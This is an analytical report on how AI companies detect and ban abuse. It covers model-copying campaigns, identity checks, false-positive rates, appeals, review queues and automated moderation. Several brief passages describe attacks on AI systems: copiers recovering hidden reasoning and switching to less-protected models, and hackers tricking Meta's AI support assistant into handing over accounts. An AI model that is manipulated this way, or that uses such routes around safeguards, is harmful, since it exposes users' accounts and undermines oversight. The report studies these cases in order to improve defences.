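| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Not stated | February |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Not stated | February |
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July 2026 | September |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July 2026 | September |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 | September |
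| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 | September |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 | September |

Alibaba's total averages about 1.6 million exchanges a day, enough to pass the combined February figure in about ten days. Anthropic supplied these numbers and named the accused companies, which it competes with, and it supports US export controls against China. Anthropic says other companies saw the same actors in some of the February cases, but outsiders can't check the account data.

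Individual requests look harmless. Anthropic's example is a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, which plenty of real customers might write. It becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times. Moonshot used several types of account, which made it harder to recognise the activity as one campaign.

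Counting requests per account would catch only some campaigns. At its peak, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, an average of at most about 860 per account. That is a lot for a person typing questions, but probably not for a business using automated software. Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days, using a network of 5,380 accounts. If it spread them evenly, each account sent fewer than six a day.

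Moonshot's traffic was also hard to recognise because it came from people doing real tasks, who thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model. A classifier that looks for repetitive, machine-written prompts would have found little to flag in those requests.

One network that resold access made detection harder still by mixing requests meant to copy a model with unrelated customers' requests. It ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Such networks spread their traffic across Anthropic's own API and the cloud companies' services, and replace each banned account with a new one. Anthropic can share technical indicators with the cloud companies, but each company must find the matching accounts in its own records.

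Banning copiers halfway through a campaign may prevent much less than half of their benefit, because in Anthropic's research, copying produced significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. Copiers also adapt quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

Anthropic has therefore tried to make Claude's answers less useful to copiers. Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning, which is less useful as training material than the full text. This works even against accounts that Anthropic hasn't found, though several of the companies found ways to recover some of the full reasoning.

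Stronger safeguards at one company can also push abuse towards another. According to Anthropic, Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, first tried to copy the hacking abilities of Fable 5. It gave up because of the model's safeguards, then turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's best model, which Zhipu's employees considered less protected.

### What identity checks can stop

Anthropic began asking some users for proof of identity in April 2026. TechRadar reported at the time that the company would require identification for "certain capabilities". According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, a user must photograph a physical, government-issued document and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must also supply its legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic can require a check when it detects signs of resale or use from an unsupported country,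 and it bans accounts that fail.

A check like this makes fake accounts more expensive, which matters because each one may earn very little. Poison Claude said it charged buyers 5 to 15% of the official price. At that rate, an account with $100 in free credit brings in $5 to $15. If a reseller had to pay someone $20 to show a passport for each account, it would lose money on every one. This leaves out other income, such as from selling buyers' conversations to AI companies. A $20 cost also wouldn't deter a large company that wants to copy a model.

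Without such a cost, software can attempt sign-ups in bulk. Okta counted more than 105,000 automated attempts to open accounts at one AI video company, from only 251 internet addresses. Kirk says they happened within one month of 2026, but Okta's technical report gives a period of three years, so the pace is uncertain.

Identity checks are much less effective against the other ways of getting access. A stolen key may belong to a customer who passed every check. A company can register a front business with genuine papers, and according to Anthropic, MiniMax ran its own resale service through a shell company with no obvious link to it. The Russian-speaking group that attacked AI companies had also got past identity checks at other online services, in part by tricking real people into completing them. Anthropic's checks might never apply to a reseller whose account is with Amazon.

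Alibaba's 151 million exchanges came in the three months after the checks began. Anthropic at first asked only some users to verify themselves, which clearly left enough accounts available for a very large campaign. The campaign therefore isn't a fair test of universal checks, and Anthropic doesn't say how many of Alibaba's accounts had to verify.

Honest users give up some privacy to pass the checks. The Next Web's *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* reports that Anthropic may collect a template of a user's facial geometry, which people can't change after a leak as they can a password. Anthropic told TechCrunch that this applied to a "small subset" of users whose accounts it had flagged. An outside firm, Persona, holds the documents and selfies. Anthropic says it doesn't copy the images but can look at them, for instance to decide an appeal.

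Anthropic applies that privacy policy, in force since July, only to consumer accounts, even though much of the fraud runs through the API. API customers have separate commercial agreements.

Some people can't pass an identity check. Anthropic refuses expired passports, temporary paper documents and digital driving licences, so a refugee with a temporary permit could lose access without having done anything wrong. Others, such as a journalist researching a violent group, may have good reasons not to link their name to their questions. Checking only flagged accounts affects fewer people, but some of those accounts will have been flagged by mistake.

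The case for vetting people before giving them access to advanced AI capabilities in biology also applies to a customer who wants to run thousands of hacking tools at once. Checking that customer's registration papers before granting access might make a later ban harder to evade.

Okta recommends passkeys, a technology it sells. Passkeys are login credentials tied to a physical device, and software can't create them in bulk. Okta hasn't yet seen them used in any of the sign-up fraud it tracks. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because fraudsters have no reason to use passkeys while most services let them sign up without one. Okta also suggests replacing permanent API keys with credentials that expire quickly, which would limit how long a thief could use a stolen one.

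### How many banned users return?

None of the large AI companies seems to publish the rate at which banned customers return. Anthropic's half-yearly totals don't show how many of the people it banned came back, and they count accounts rather than people. If one operator's network replaces 20,000 banned accounts with 20,000 new ones and Anthropic bans those too, the total rises by 40,000.

The case reports suggest that determined abusers often return. All three companies that Anthropic accused in February of copying its models appear again in the September report. DeepSeek's second campaign was about 80 times the size of its first, though better detection could explain some of the increase. These companies are wealthy and strongly motivated, so their persistence is weak evidence of how individuals banned for minor misuse would behave.

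A published rate of banned customers returning would be hard to interpret, because a company can count only the returns it recognises. Suppose it bans 1,000 people and 400 of them come back. If it recognises half of those, it will report a return rate of 20%. If it improves its detection and recognises 90%, the reported rate will rise to 36%, which will make the company look worse even though no more people came back.

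## How do wrongful bans limit speed?

A company that bans an account within minutes of an alert has little time to check whether the alert was right. When abuse is rare, most alerts are wrong even if the classifier is very good, so immediately banning every flagged account means banning mostly innocent people.

### Most alarms about rare abuse are false

Suppose a service has 100 million accounts, of which 10,000 are abusive. Its classifier catches 99% of the abusive accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the legitimate ones. It therefore flags 9,900 abusive accounts and about 100,000 legitimate ones, so only about 9% of the accounts it flags are abusive.

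The general formula is

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

Here b is the share of accounts that are abusive (the base rate), r is the recall, and f is the false-positive rate, the share of legitimate accounts that the classifier flags. When b is tiny, there are so many legitimate accounts that even a small f flags more of them than there are abusive accounts. Better recall barely improves precision, which would still be 9% if the classifier caught every abuser.

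To reach 90% precision while catching the same 9,900 abusers, the classifier could flag at most 1,100 innocent accounts. Its false-positive rate would have to be about 0.001%, some 90 times lower than before.

The original classifier would work fine against common abuse. If one account in 100 were abusive, it would flag 990,000 abusers and 99,000 innocent users, so 91% of the accounts it flagged would be abusive. This helps explain why a company can let software ban mass-produced fake accounts but wants a person to read a conversation about violence before banning the user.

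Reviewing each flagged account before banning it improves precision but takes time. Suppose reviewers check all 110,000 flagged accounts and vote to ban 95% of the abusers and 1% of the innocent users. The company bans about 9,400 abusers and 1,000 innocent users, so about 90% of its bans are correct. If each case waits one day, the 9,900 flagged abusers get a combined 9,900 extra days of access, and reviewers wrongly clear about 500 of them. In return, about 99,000 innocent users keep their accounts.

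The company could also wait for the classifier to flag the account again the next day. If the classifier's mistakes on different days were unrelated, only about 100 innocent users would get a second flag, and precision would rise to 99%. But mistakes tend to repeat. For example, a security tester whose work looks like hacking one day will probably be flagged again the next.

How much precision a company needs depends on what is at stake. Let p be the chance that a flagged account is abusive, H the harm that an immediate ban prevents if it is, and C the harm the ban does if it isn't. Acting immediately does more good than harm on average if

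H / C > (1 − p) / p

If only 9% of bans are correct, each correct ban has to prevent about ten times the harm a wrongful ban causes for the policy to do more good than harm, but if 90% are correct, it only has to prevent a ninth as much. A company could therefore reasonably require much less evidence to cut off someone who seems to be modifying a dangerous virus than to cut off a suspected spammer.

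### Anthropic's bans and reversals

Every six months, Anthropic publishes rounded totals for its bans, the appeals it receives and the bans it overturns. The percentages below are calculated from those totals.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Appeals per 100 bans | Reversals per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
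| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6 |

Between the last two periods, bans and appeals each grew about eightfold, while reversals grew 25-fold. Anthropic doesn't give a reason.

One possible explanation for the jump is a change in the grounds for bans. In August 2025, Anthropic listed only Usage Policy violations as grounds for action against an account. By January 2026, it had added breaches of its other terms and of its rules on supported regions. But Anthropic had already included the longer list with its figures for late 2025, when only 3.3% of appeals succeeded, so the change can't explain the jump by itself. The identity checks that began in April 2026 may have led to more bans that people could overturn by providing documents. A single faulty detection system could also have caused the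 jump, or reviewers may have become more generous.

The share of appeals that succeed isn't the share of bans that were wrong, because not everyone who is banned appeals. The 42,000 reversals are 0.4% of all bans in early 2026. If everyone who didn't appeal had as good a case as those who did, 10.6% of the bans, or about 1.2 million, would have been wrong. The true error rate could be anywhere between 0.4% and 10.6%, or perhaps outside that range, since a reversal can itself be a mistake.

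People who run thousands of fake accounts have little reason to appeal bans, because they can open new accounts. Most of these bans are correct, so the real error rate is below 10.6%. But they also inflate the total, which makes the 0.4% look more reassuring than it is. For example, if 11 million of the bans hit mass-produced accounts, nearly all of the 42,000 reversals would probably come from the other 400,000 bans, a reversal rate of roughly one in ten.

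Meta breaks down its Facebook figures by reason, which shows how much a total can hide. In the first half of 2025, it closed 108.7 million accounts in the EU and received complaints about 3.5% of them, the same share as Anthropic a year later.

| Reason for closing the account | Accounts closed | Complaints per 100 closures | Restored per 100 closures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account integrity | 106,327,442 | 2.7 | 0.5 |
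| Fraud and deception | 320,008 | 37 | 13 |
| All reasons | 108,743,431 | 3.5 | 0.8 |

"Account integrity" probably consists mostly of fake accounts. Among people accused of fraud, complaints were about 14 times as common, and Meta restored about one account for every eight it closed. Some of those complaints concern accounts Meta closed in an earlier period, and Meta points out that restoring an account doesn't always mean closing it was a mistake. Still, the total alone would make wrongful closures look very rare. Anthropic's total could hide a similar difference between fake accounts and customers accused of something serious.

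Other bans may follow a company's rules without involving any misuse. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026), eligibility for Claude depends on where users live and who controls their company, and China is an unsupported region. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned* (2026) reports complaints from people who lost access after verifying their identity with Russian documents. One was a paying subscriber in New Zealand, according to Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026), and Anthropic hasn't confirmed that nationality was the reason.

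The people who decide appeals make mistakes too. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that independent dispute bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025. The roughly 1,800 disputes were probably stronger than most, but a rejected appeal is still weak evidence that a ban was right.

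### Platforms' figures for their classifiers

Appeals reveal only the errors that somebody complains about. Platforms must also tell the EU how accurate their automated systems are, and Trujillo and colleagues collected the figures for late 2025. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that were right, including decisions to leave something alone.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Violations in the sample (calculated) |
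|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 1% or less |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | Under 2% |
| YouTube | 0.989 | 0.864 | 0.0015 | 1% |
| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 3–11% |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 63–86% |
| X | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.987 | 75% |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | 96% |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | No possible value |

The last column doesn't come from the platforms. If accuracy (A), precision (P) and recall (R) all describe the same sample of content, they determine what share v of that sample broke the rules:

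v = (1 − A) / (1 − R + R(1/P − 1))

The numerator is the share of all decisions that were wrong. The denominator is the number of wrong decisions (missed violations plus false flags) divided by the number of violations.

The results suggest that the platforms ran very different tests. About 1% of YouTube's sample broke the rules, compared with 96% of TikTok's. A system that flagged everything in TikTok's sample would have had a precision of 96%, so TikTok's reported 97.6% is only slightly better. TikTok may have tested its classifier on content that another system or a user had already flagged. In that case, its recall figure excludes violations that nobody noticed.

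YouTube's classifier had a recall of 0.0015, meaning it found three of every 2,000 violations. It still got 98.9% of its decisions right because about 99% of the sample was harmless, so a system that never flagged anything would have been practically as accurate.

Snapchat's three figures can't all describe the same sample, since its precision and recall imply an accuracy of at least 89%. Some platforms may have averaged separate results for different countries, which would also distort their figures in the last column. The EU wanted results for each of its 24 official languages, but only Facebook and Instagram covered them all, and X covered seven.

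Recall is also hard to measure. The classifier in the opening example misses 100 abusers among the almost 100 million accounts it didn't flag. Reviewers who checked a million of those accounts at random would expect to find one. Precision is much easier to measure, because checking a few hundred flagged accounts is enough for a decent estimate. AI developers therefore have much less excuse for not publishing precision than for not publishing recall, which they can reasonably say is hard to measure.

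YouTube's recall figure also conflicts with what its owner says elsewhere. Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025), which covers the first half of the year, says that automated systems detect the "overwhelming majority" of violating content on YouTube. Perhaps the recall figure counts only removals that software made by itself, but that is a guess.

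Facebook's recall of 0.52 is easier to believe. If it's right, the classifier misses about half of all violations. Facebook could catch more by lowering its threshold, but it would also remove more innocent posts.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) estimated that about one in ten removals on Facebook and Instagram was a mistake. The latest figures, in Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), are similar, with about 91% of removals correct on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. These figures cover all enforcement worldwide, which may be why they are lower than the 96% and 97% in the EU filings.

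Meta also says its mistakes in late 2025 amounted to less than one in every 1,000 posts produced. That rate sounds far better because it is a share of all posts, including those nobody considered removing.

### What a wrongful suspension costs

The harm of a wrongful ban, C in the formula above, is small for someone who asks a chatbot for recipes but can be very large for a company that has built its work around one model.

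Belo, an Argentine financial technology firm, lost access to Claude on a Friday in April 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) reports that more than 60 accounts stopped working, and employees lost access to the conversation histories and integrations they used every day. Anthropic's email cited a violation of its usage policy but didn't specify the violation, and Belo could appeal only through an online form. Anthropic restored access after 15 hours and said the ban had been a false positive.

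By then, Belo's chief executive had complained publicly and the story had spread. The publicity may have sped up the correction, so a firm without an audience might wait much longer than 15 hours. An entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* (2026), attributes the suspensions to automated safeguards, but its summary is AI-generated, so it adds little to the press reports.

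Other stories come from customers and are unverified. index.vn repeats a claim that a US agricultural technology firm lost all 110 of its Claude accounts, had no official reply 36 hours after appealing, and kept receiving bills. On OpenAI's community forum, cucumberEl wrote in *Reports of Widespread False-Positive Account Suspensions* that OpenAI suspended an account four days after its owner renewed a subscription and answered every appeal with an automated rejection. An OpenAI employee then found the case and added a follow-up. Some people who complain in public will have broken the rules, and companies can rarely answer in detail without revealing private information.

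OpenAI has admitted at least once, in an undated notice on its status page, that an issue caused some accounts to be "incorrectly suspended". It wrote that it had restored access and was sorting out the effects on subscriptions and credits, but didn't say how many accounts were involved.

If an API customer such as the homework helper with 20,000 pupils lost its key for 15 hours, none of the pupils could use the product that evening, and the firm might have to refund schools. Keeping a second company's model ready would make any suspension less harmful, but the firm would have to test its product on both models and pay for the extra work.

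Vague explanations make the damage from a wrongful ban last longer. In the forum post *Paid Tier 3 Gemini API User Suspended for “Hijacked Resources”*, a paying customer of Google's Gemini API wrote that Google had suspended a project for "abusive activity consistent with hijacked resources". The customer couldn't tell whether somebody had stolen a key or Google's systems had flagged the customer's own gateway, and so replaced the keys, tightened the request limits and went through the logs. If the account is true, one more sentence from Google could have prevented most of that work. Companies have a reason to be vague, though, because the same sentence would help a real abuser avoid the next alert.

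### Acting before the decision

A company has options between a ban and doing nothing while it investigates. The table uses the 110,000 flagged accounts from the opening example and assumes that a review takes one day. In every option that includes a review, reviewers still wrongly clear about 500 abusers.

| What the company does | Abuse during the review | Effect on innocent users |
|---|---|---|
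| Bans immediately, without review | None | 100,000 banned |
| Reviews, then bans | 9,900 days of access | 1,000 banned |
| Pauses the account, reviews, then bans | None | 100,000 paused for a day, 1,000 of them banned |
| Caps requests at a tenth of normal, reviews, then bans | The equivalent of 990 days | 100,000 slowed for a day, 1,000 of them banned |

Pausing an account stops abuse as quickly as banning it and does much less harm to innocent users. At 9% precision, about ten innocent users are flagged for every abuser, so an immediate ban is worthwhile only if stopping one abuser prevents as much harm as about ten wrongful bans cause. If losing access for a day harms a user a tenth as much as losing the account, a pause is worthwhile once it prevents as much harm as about one wrongful ban causes.

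But 100,000 interruptions are a lot, and a pause is short only if the review is quick. Anthropic can put a whole organisation on hold because of "unusual activity". Members can request a review, and their personal accounts keep working. Anthropic doesn't say how long these holds last, but its help page about them warned that replies to appeals were taking longer than normal after a recent launch. If a review takes three weeks, a small firm may lose its customers before it regains access.

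A usage cap suits abuse that depends on volume. It could limit a fraudster who sends 100 scam letters a day to ten, while most ordinary users would hardly notice. But a cap is nearly useless against someone who needs a single dangerous answer, and it could still break a busy API customer's product.

Companies can also restrict individual requests by refusing them or sending them to a weaker model. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in June to tell people when it rejects or downgrades a request over national security concerns. Without this notice, innocent users can't object and may unknowingly rely on a worse answer. But notifying everyone also shows abusers which requests to rephrase or take elsewhere. That drawback seems acceptable when a mistake affects only one answer, though less so for the most dangerous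 subjects.

Mistaken warnings do even less harm, and warnings work best on people who didn't mean any harm. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) mentions a survey in which nearly half of the respondents said they hadn't known the rule they broke. People who break a rule have a reason to claim they didn't know it, but even if only half of them were honest, a warning could have been enough for nearly a quarter of the respondents. Meta also lets some users remove a strike, a mark against their account, by learning about its rules. More than 7.1 million Facebook users were eligible within three months, according to Meta's *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, though that doesn't show that they broke fewer rules afterwards.

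Anthropic bases its warnings to API customers on violations across the whole account, so a few end users could get an entire firm warned. A warning makes little sense when the next request could cause serious harm.

Companies can also reduce mistakes by testing a new classifier before it affects anyone. Meta first runs new tools in a mode that only records what they would have done, and reviewers check the results against current content. This delays protection against a new kind of abuse until the trial ends, though a company could still send the most serious flags to a person to act on in the meantime.

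### Fast appeals

A company can ban accounts more quickly if it can correct wrongful bans within a day. Google's advertising business suggests that such fast correction is possible on a large scale. It suspended 39.2 million advertiser accounts in 2024, according to PPC Land (2025). In November 2025, Google announced in *We've significantly improved the accuracy of advertiser account suspensions* that it had cut incorrect suspensions by over 80% and was resolving 99% of appeals within 24 hours. It credited clearer policies, better use of AI in detection, and a better review process.

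Google doesn't explain how it counted incorrect suspensions, and a quick answer can still be wrong. Advertisers also pay Google directly, which gives it a strong motive to get them back. But AI companies have paying customers too, and Anthropic's 398,000 appeals in six months come to about 2,200 a day, roughly a tenth of the 21,000 daily complaints Facebook gets about closed accounts in the EU alone. Meta took a median of 0.9 hours to decide all user complaints about its actions on Facebook and Instagram. At that speed, software may well make many of the decisions, and it could repeat the original mistake on appeal.

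Relying on appeals also means that wrongly banned users have to report the errors themselves. Under the pause in the table, reviewers check every flagged account. Banning everyone immediately and waiting for appeals requires much less reviewing, but if only half of the 100,000 innocent users appeal, at least 50,000 stay banned.

Independent review would give people who lose an appeal another chance, but so far it has been too slow to help a business that a ban has taken offline. Google reported that outside dispute bodies took a median of 92 days on Google Maps cases and 151 days on YouTube cases. They reversed all 12 YouTube decisions they ruled on. If an API ban took as long to reverse as the median YouTube case, a firm that depends on the API would be without it for about five months.

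## How much review can staff and automation get through?

How long a paused account waits for review depends on how many reviewers the company has, but a team that has kept up comfortably for months can fall days behind after a fairly small increase in work.

### Why a little more work can mean a long wait

Suppose ten reviewers each close 10 cases an hour, so together they can handle 100. Even if only 90 cases arrive in an average hour, some will have to wait, because cases don't arrive evenly. Forty may come in within ten minutes, followed by a quiet spell in which some reviewers have nothing to do. They can't use that time to review cases that haven't arrived yet, so cases still pile up during busy spells.

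If arrivals and review times both vary randomly, and all cases go into one pooled queue, the average time from a case's arrival to its closure is

T = 1 / (c − a)

Here c is the number of cases the team can close per hour, and a is the number that arrive per hour. T is six minutes when a is 90 and one hour when a is 99.

| Cases arriving per hour | Average time, simple formula | Average time, ten separate reviewers |
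|---|---|---|
| 80 | 3 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 90 | 6 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 95 | 12 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 99 | 60 minutes | 64 minutes |

The simple formula treats the team as one very fast reviewer. Each person actually needs about six minutes per case, which adds roughly four minutes to every figure. Either way, the last 10% of extra work causes nearly all the added delay.

The queue grows whenever more than 100 cases arrive an hour. Suppose 150 an hour arrive for eight hours, perhaps because a new model has attracted abusers or a faulty classifier has started flagging far too many users. The team falls behind by 50 cases an hour and ends the surge with 400 waiting. When arrivals return to 90 an hour, the team can reduce the backlog by only 10 an hour, so clearing it takes another 40 hours. That is a full working week for a team that works eight hours a day and receives cases only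 in those hours. Borrowing ten more reviewers after the surge would clear the backlog in under four hours.

A company can handle urgent cases quickly by having reviewers take them first. Suppose 10 of the 99 cases that arrive each hour are urgent. Under the simple formula's assumptions, an urgent case takes a little over a minute on average, and the others take 67 minutes instead of 60. The average over all cases is still an hour. If the company labels half of its cases urgent, those still take under two minutes, but the rest take two hours.

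Priority lanes also make triage mistakes more harmful, because a credible threat sent to the ordinary lane waits longer than it would have in a single queue. Moving a case up after a set wait limits the harm but slows the urgent lane a little.

Merging duplicate reports saves work without making anyone wait. TikTok received 56,549 user reports of illegal hate speech in the second half of 2025, about only 30,128 pieces of content, according to Social Media Today. Making one decision per piece of content instead of one per report would mean 47% fewer decisions. TikTok reviewed 88.7% of user-flagged content within 24 hours.

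### How many reviewers companies have

The EU requires the largest online platforms to publish how many people moderate their content and which languages those people know, but the disclosures are hard to compare.

| Platform | Moderators | Period | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 6,024 | Late 2025 | No breakdown |
| TikTok | 3,674 (calculated) | Late 2025 | In early 2024, nobody dedicated to Maltese or Irish |
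| X | 1,275 | April to September, apparently 2024 | 1,117 work mainly in English |

The YouTube figure comes from Trujillo and colleagues, who also report that Meta counts one pool of moderators for both Facebook and Instagram. Meta uses some of them, such as Spanish and Portuguese speakers, for content from outside the EU, so its headcount overstates the staff available for European cases.

Shopifreaks' *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026) gives 3,738 moderators for the first half of 2026, 64 more than in the previous half-year, so TikTok had 3,674 in the second half of 2025. It had 6,354 in the first half of 2024 (Kroet, 2024), so it had cut about 42% of its moderators by then, while its audience grew.

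Software handles most of the remaining work. TikTok removed about 112 million pieces of content in the second half of 2025, and its automated systems handled 93.8% of violating content without human review, Social Media Today reports. The other 6.2% would be about 6.9 million pieces, or 1,900 per moderator over the six months, not counting content they reviewed and left up. Without the software, the same staff would have had to make about 30,000 removals each.

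Other platforms automate heavily too. *Trading nuance for scale?* analysed 439 million EU moderation records from eight large platforms and found that software enforced the vast majority of decisions. The exact share is uncertain. Trujillo and colleagues found that Facebook and Instagram labelled no decisions as fully automated in the EU database, although Meta reported extensive automation in its periodic filings.

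A company with many moderators can also have very few for some languages. In its filing, X lists 69 moderators who work mainly in German, 67 in French and one in Italian. Two more know Italian as a second language, and one person knows Polish. X describes its moderation team as having 24-hour coverage, but a Polish speaker who works 40 hours a week is off duty for the other 128. Keeping one on duty at all times would take at least five people.

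AI developers disclose much less. In its filing for 2024, OpenAI says that trained staff review violations, internal experts check their performance, and a person handles appeals against account closures. It doesn't say how many reviewers there are, how many are contractors, or whether anyone covers nights and weekends. No other large AI developer seems to publish these figures. ChatGPT's new status under the DSA may not change this, because the staffing rule covers very large online platforms and the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine.

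The lack of information about weekend review matters most. A company with plenty of weekday reviewers can still leave a threat sent on a Friday afternoon, like the one against Anthropic's chief executive, unread for two days.

### Delays that hiring doesn't quickly fix

YouTube received 36 removal orders from EU authorities in the first half of 2025. According to Google, it took a median of 17 days to act on them or decline to. In the same period it received 741,820 notices from users and organisations, and it took a median of less than a day to act on those.

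There were only 36 orders, so volume can't explain why they were slow. Most concerned hate speech, and the decision may have depended on one country's law, so an extra hundred general reviewers would probably have sped them up very little. By contrast, more than half of the notices were about copyright, which is often easier to check, and software processed about 30% of the notices with no human involvement.

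According to X, a moderator checks a reported post against X's own rules and then against local law. If the post isn't clearly illegal, the moderator can ask for a second or third opinion, then pass the case to policy or legal specialists, who can take it to the company's lawyers. The case may have to wait at each step. X's median time to handle government orders against illegal speech ranged from 5.7 to 46.8 hours, depending on the country, though there were only five such orders.

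Second opinions also reduce the number of cases a team can close. If one case in ten needs three reviewers instead of one, the ten reviewers in the example have to give 120 opinions for every 100 cases. They can then close only 83 cases an hour, so they would fall further behind every hour if 90 kept arriving. At OpenAI, roughly a dozen employees reportedly looked at the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account. That may have been sensible for one account, but a company couldn't do it for thousands of accounts a day.

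Rules about who may read a case, such as Microsoft's restriction on reviewing European customers' prompts, also slow review by dividing reviewers into groups that can't share work. Suppose the ten reviewers split into two such teams of five. Each team can close 50 cases an hour and receives 45. By the simple formula, the average time doubles from 6 to 12 minutes, although the company has as many staff and cases as before. Dividing reviewers by language has the same effect.

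AI misuse also raises questions that few people can answer, such as whether a grant application for virus research is dangerous. Companies could keep biologists and security engineers on call for these cases and let general reviewers handle the rest. Hiring the specialists would still take time, and keeping one biologist on duty around the clock would require at least five, as with the Polish speakers.

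Review work can also harm the people who do it. X requires its reviewers to attend sessions on resilience and vicarious trauma, the distress that comes from exposure to other people's suffering. Platformer's *The content moderation problem that isn't going away* describes how two large moderation contractors, first Cognizant and then Sama, left the business without anyone having found a good way to address the workers' suffering.

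Reviewers need time away from disturbing material, so a company has to staff for it. If each of the ten reviewers spent one hour in eight on rest, counselling or training, the team could close 87.5 cases an hour, slightly fewer than the 90 that arrive. Replacing people who leave also takes time. New moderators at X go through classroom training and then work on live cases under supervision. About a third of X's moderators had been in their current role for less than a year.

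### Replacing reviewers with language models

Language models aren't harmed by the material they review, and a company can run more of them during a surge. In March, Meta (2026) announced that it would introduce more advanced AI moderation over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. By June, language models had replaced half of all human review requests, according to a Financial Times report summarised in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. Meta wants them to handle nine out of ten tasks for certain types of content by the end of 2026.

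That doesn't mean 90% fewer reviewers, despite the headline of Hutchinson (2026), *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*. Suppose 90 cases arrive each hour, and half are easy and take three minutes each, while the hard half take nine. A model that handles all the easy cases removes half the cases but only a quarter of the work. If the company then cut its team from ten reviewers to five, they could close only about 33 of the 45 remaining cases each hour.

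In early results, Meta's systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. They also stopped 5,000 attempts a day to steal people's login details, all of which the review teams had missed. Meta says the systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas it previously covered about 80 languages.

Later tests over a wider range of violations found a smaller advantage for the models. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports Meta's claim that its language models make 13% fewer errors than people and catch 10% more violations. The early examples may have come from areas where the models were unusually strong. The same article cites expected savings of billions of dollars a year, though Meta denies that cost is the reason for the change.

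The method behind these numbers is only partly public. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) explains that the company compares each model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, and switches to the model only after it has consistently outperformed the existing system. Meta doesn't say how many cases it tests or who decides when a model and an expert disagree. If the experts' decisions count as correct by definition, a model can beat ordinary reviewers but never the experts, because whenever the model is right and the expert is wrong, the model is marked as mistaken.

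Some Meta employees describe the change very differently. They told The Guardian that the systems struggle with nuance, especially outside English, and remove legitimate posts, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), a bdnews24.com summary. Layoffs had cut some moderation teams by half or two-thirds, according to the Guardian article quoted in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026). *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that one employee tried to report a problem to certain teams and found that they no longer existed.

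Both accounts could be true. Suppose human reviewers make 100 mistakes, 80 in English and 20 in other languages. A model that makes 56 in English and 31 in other languages has made 13% fewer mistakes overall, but 55% more outside English. Meta could settle much of this argument by publishing its test results for each language.

Outside evidence that mistakes have increased is suggestive at best. Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times as many per month. Some of those takedowns may have been justified, and the count may have risen because more people learned to report takedowns to the group.

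Software can also make the same mistake everywhere at once. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions a bug that briefly more than doubled the number of false positives in late 2025. A bug can produce a surge of appeals within hours, while a confused reviewer makes a few dozen bad decisions a day. If the company has reduced its staff because the software usually works, it has fewer people to handle the appeals.

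Abusers can also attack an automated system directly. Meta's AI support assistant usually responds in under five seconds and can reset passwords. Hackers tricked it into giving them access to accounts they didn't own, and about 20,000 Instagram accounts were affected, according to Hutchinson. An AI developer that let a model reverse bans would have to expect similar attempts from the determined abusers it had banned.

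### Which decisions still need a person

Automation suits decisions that someone can check easily or undo cheaply, and those that can't wait for a person. Given the evidence so far, a reasonable division for an AI company might look like this:

| Decision | What software can do by itself | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Merge reports about the same item | Decide | A mistake is easy to undo |
| Block a match with a known abusive image | Decide | A person has already judged the original |
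| Refuse one dangerous request | Decide | No person could act before the answer appears |
| Ban mass-produced accounts | Decide, if a person hears appeals | There are too many to review one by one |
| Handle a new image that may show child abuse | Hide it until a person decides | The classifier gives only an estimate |
| Respond to sudden strange use of an API key | Pause or cap the key | Thieves work within hours, but the owner may have an explanation |
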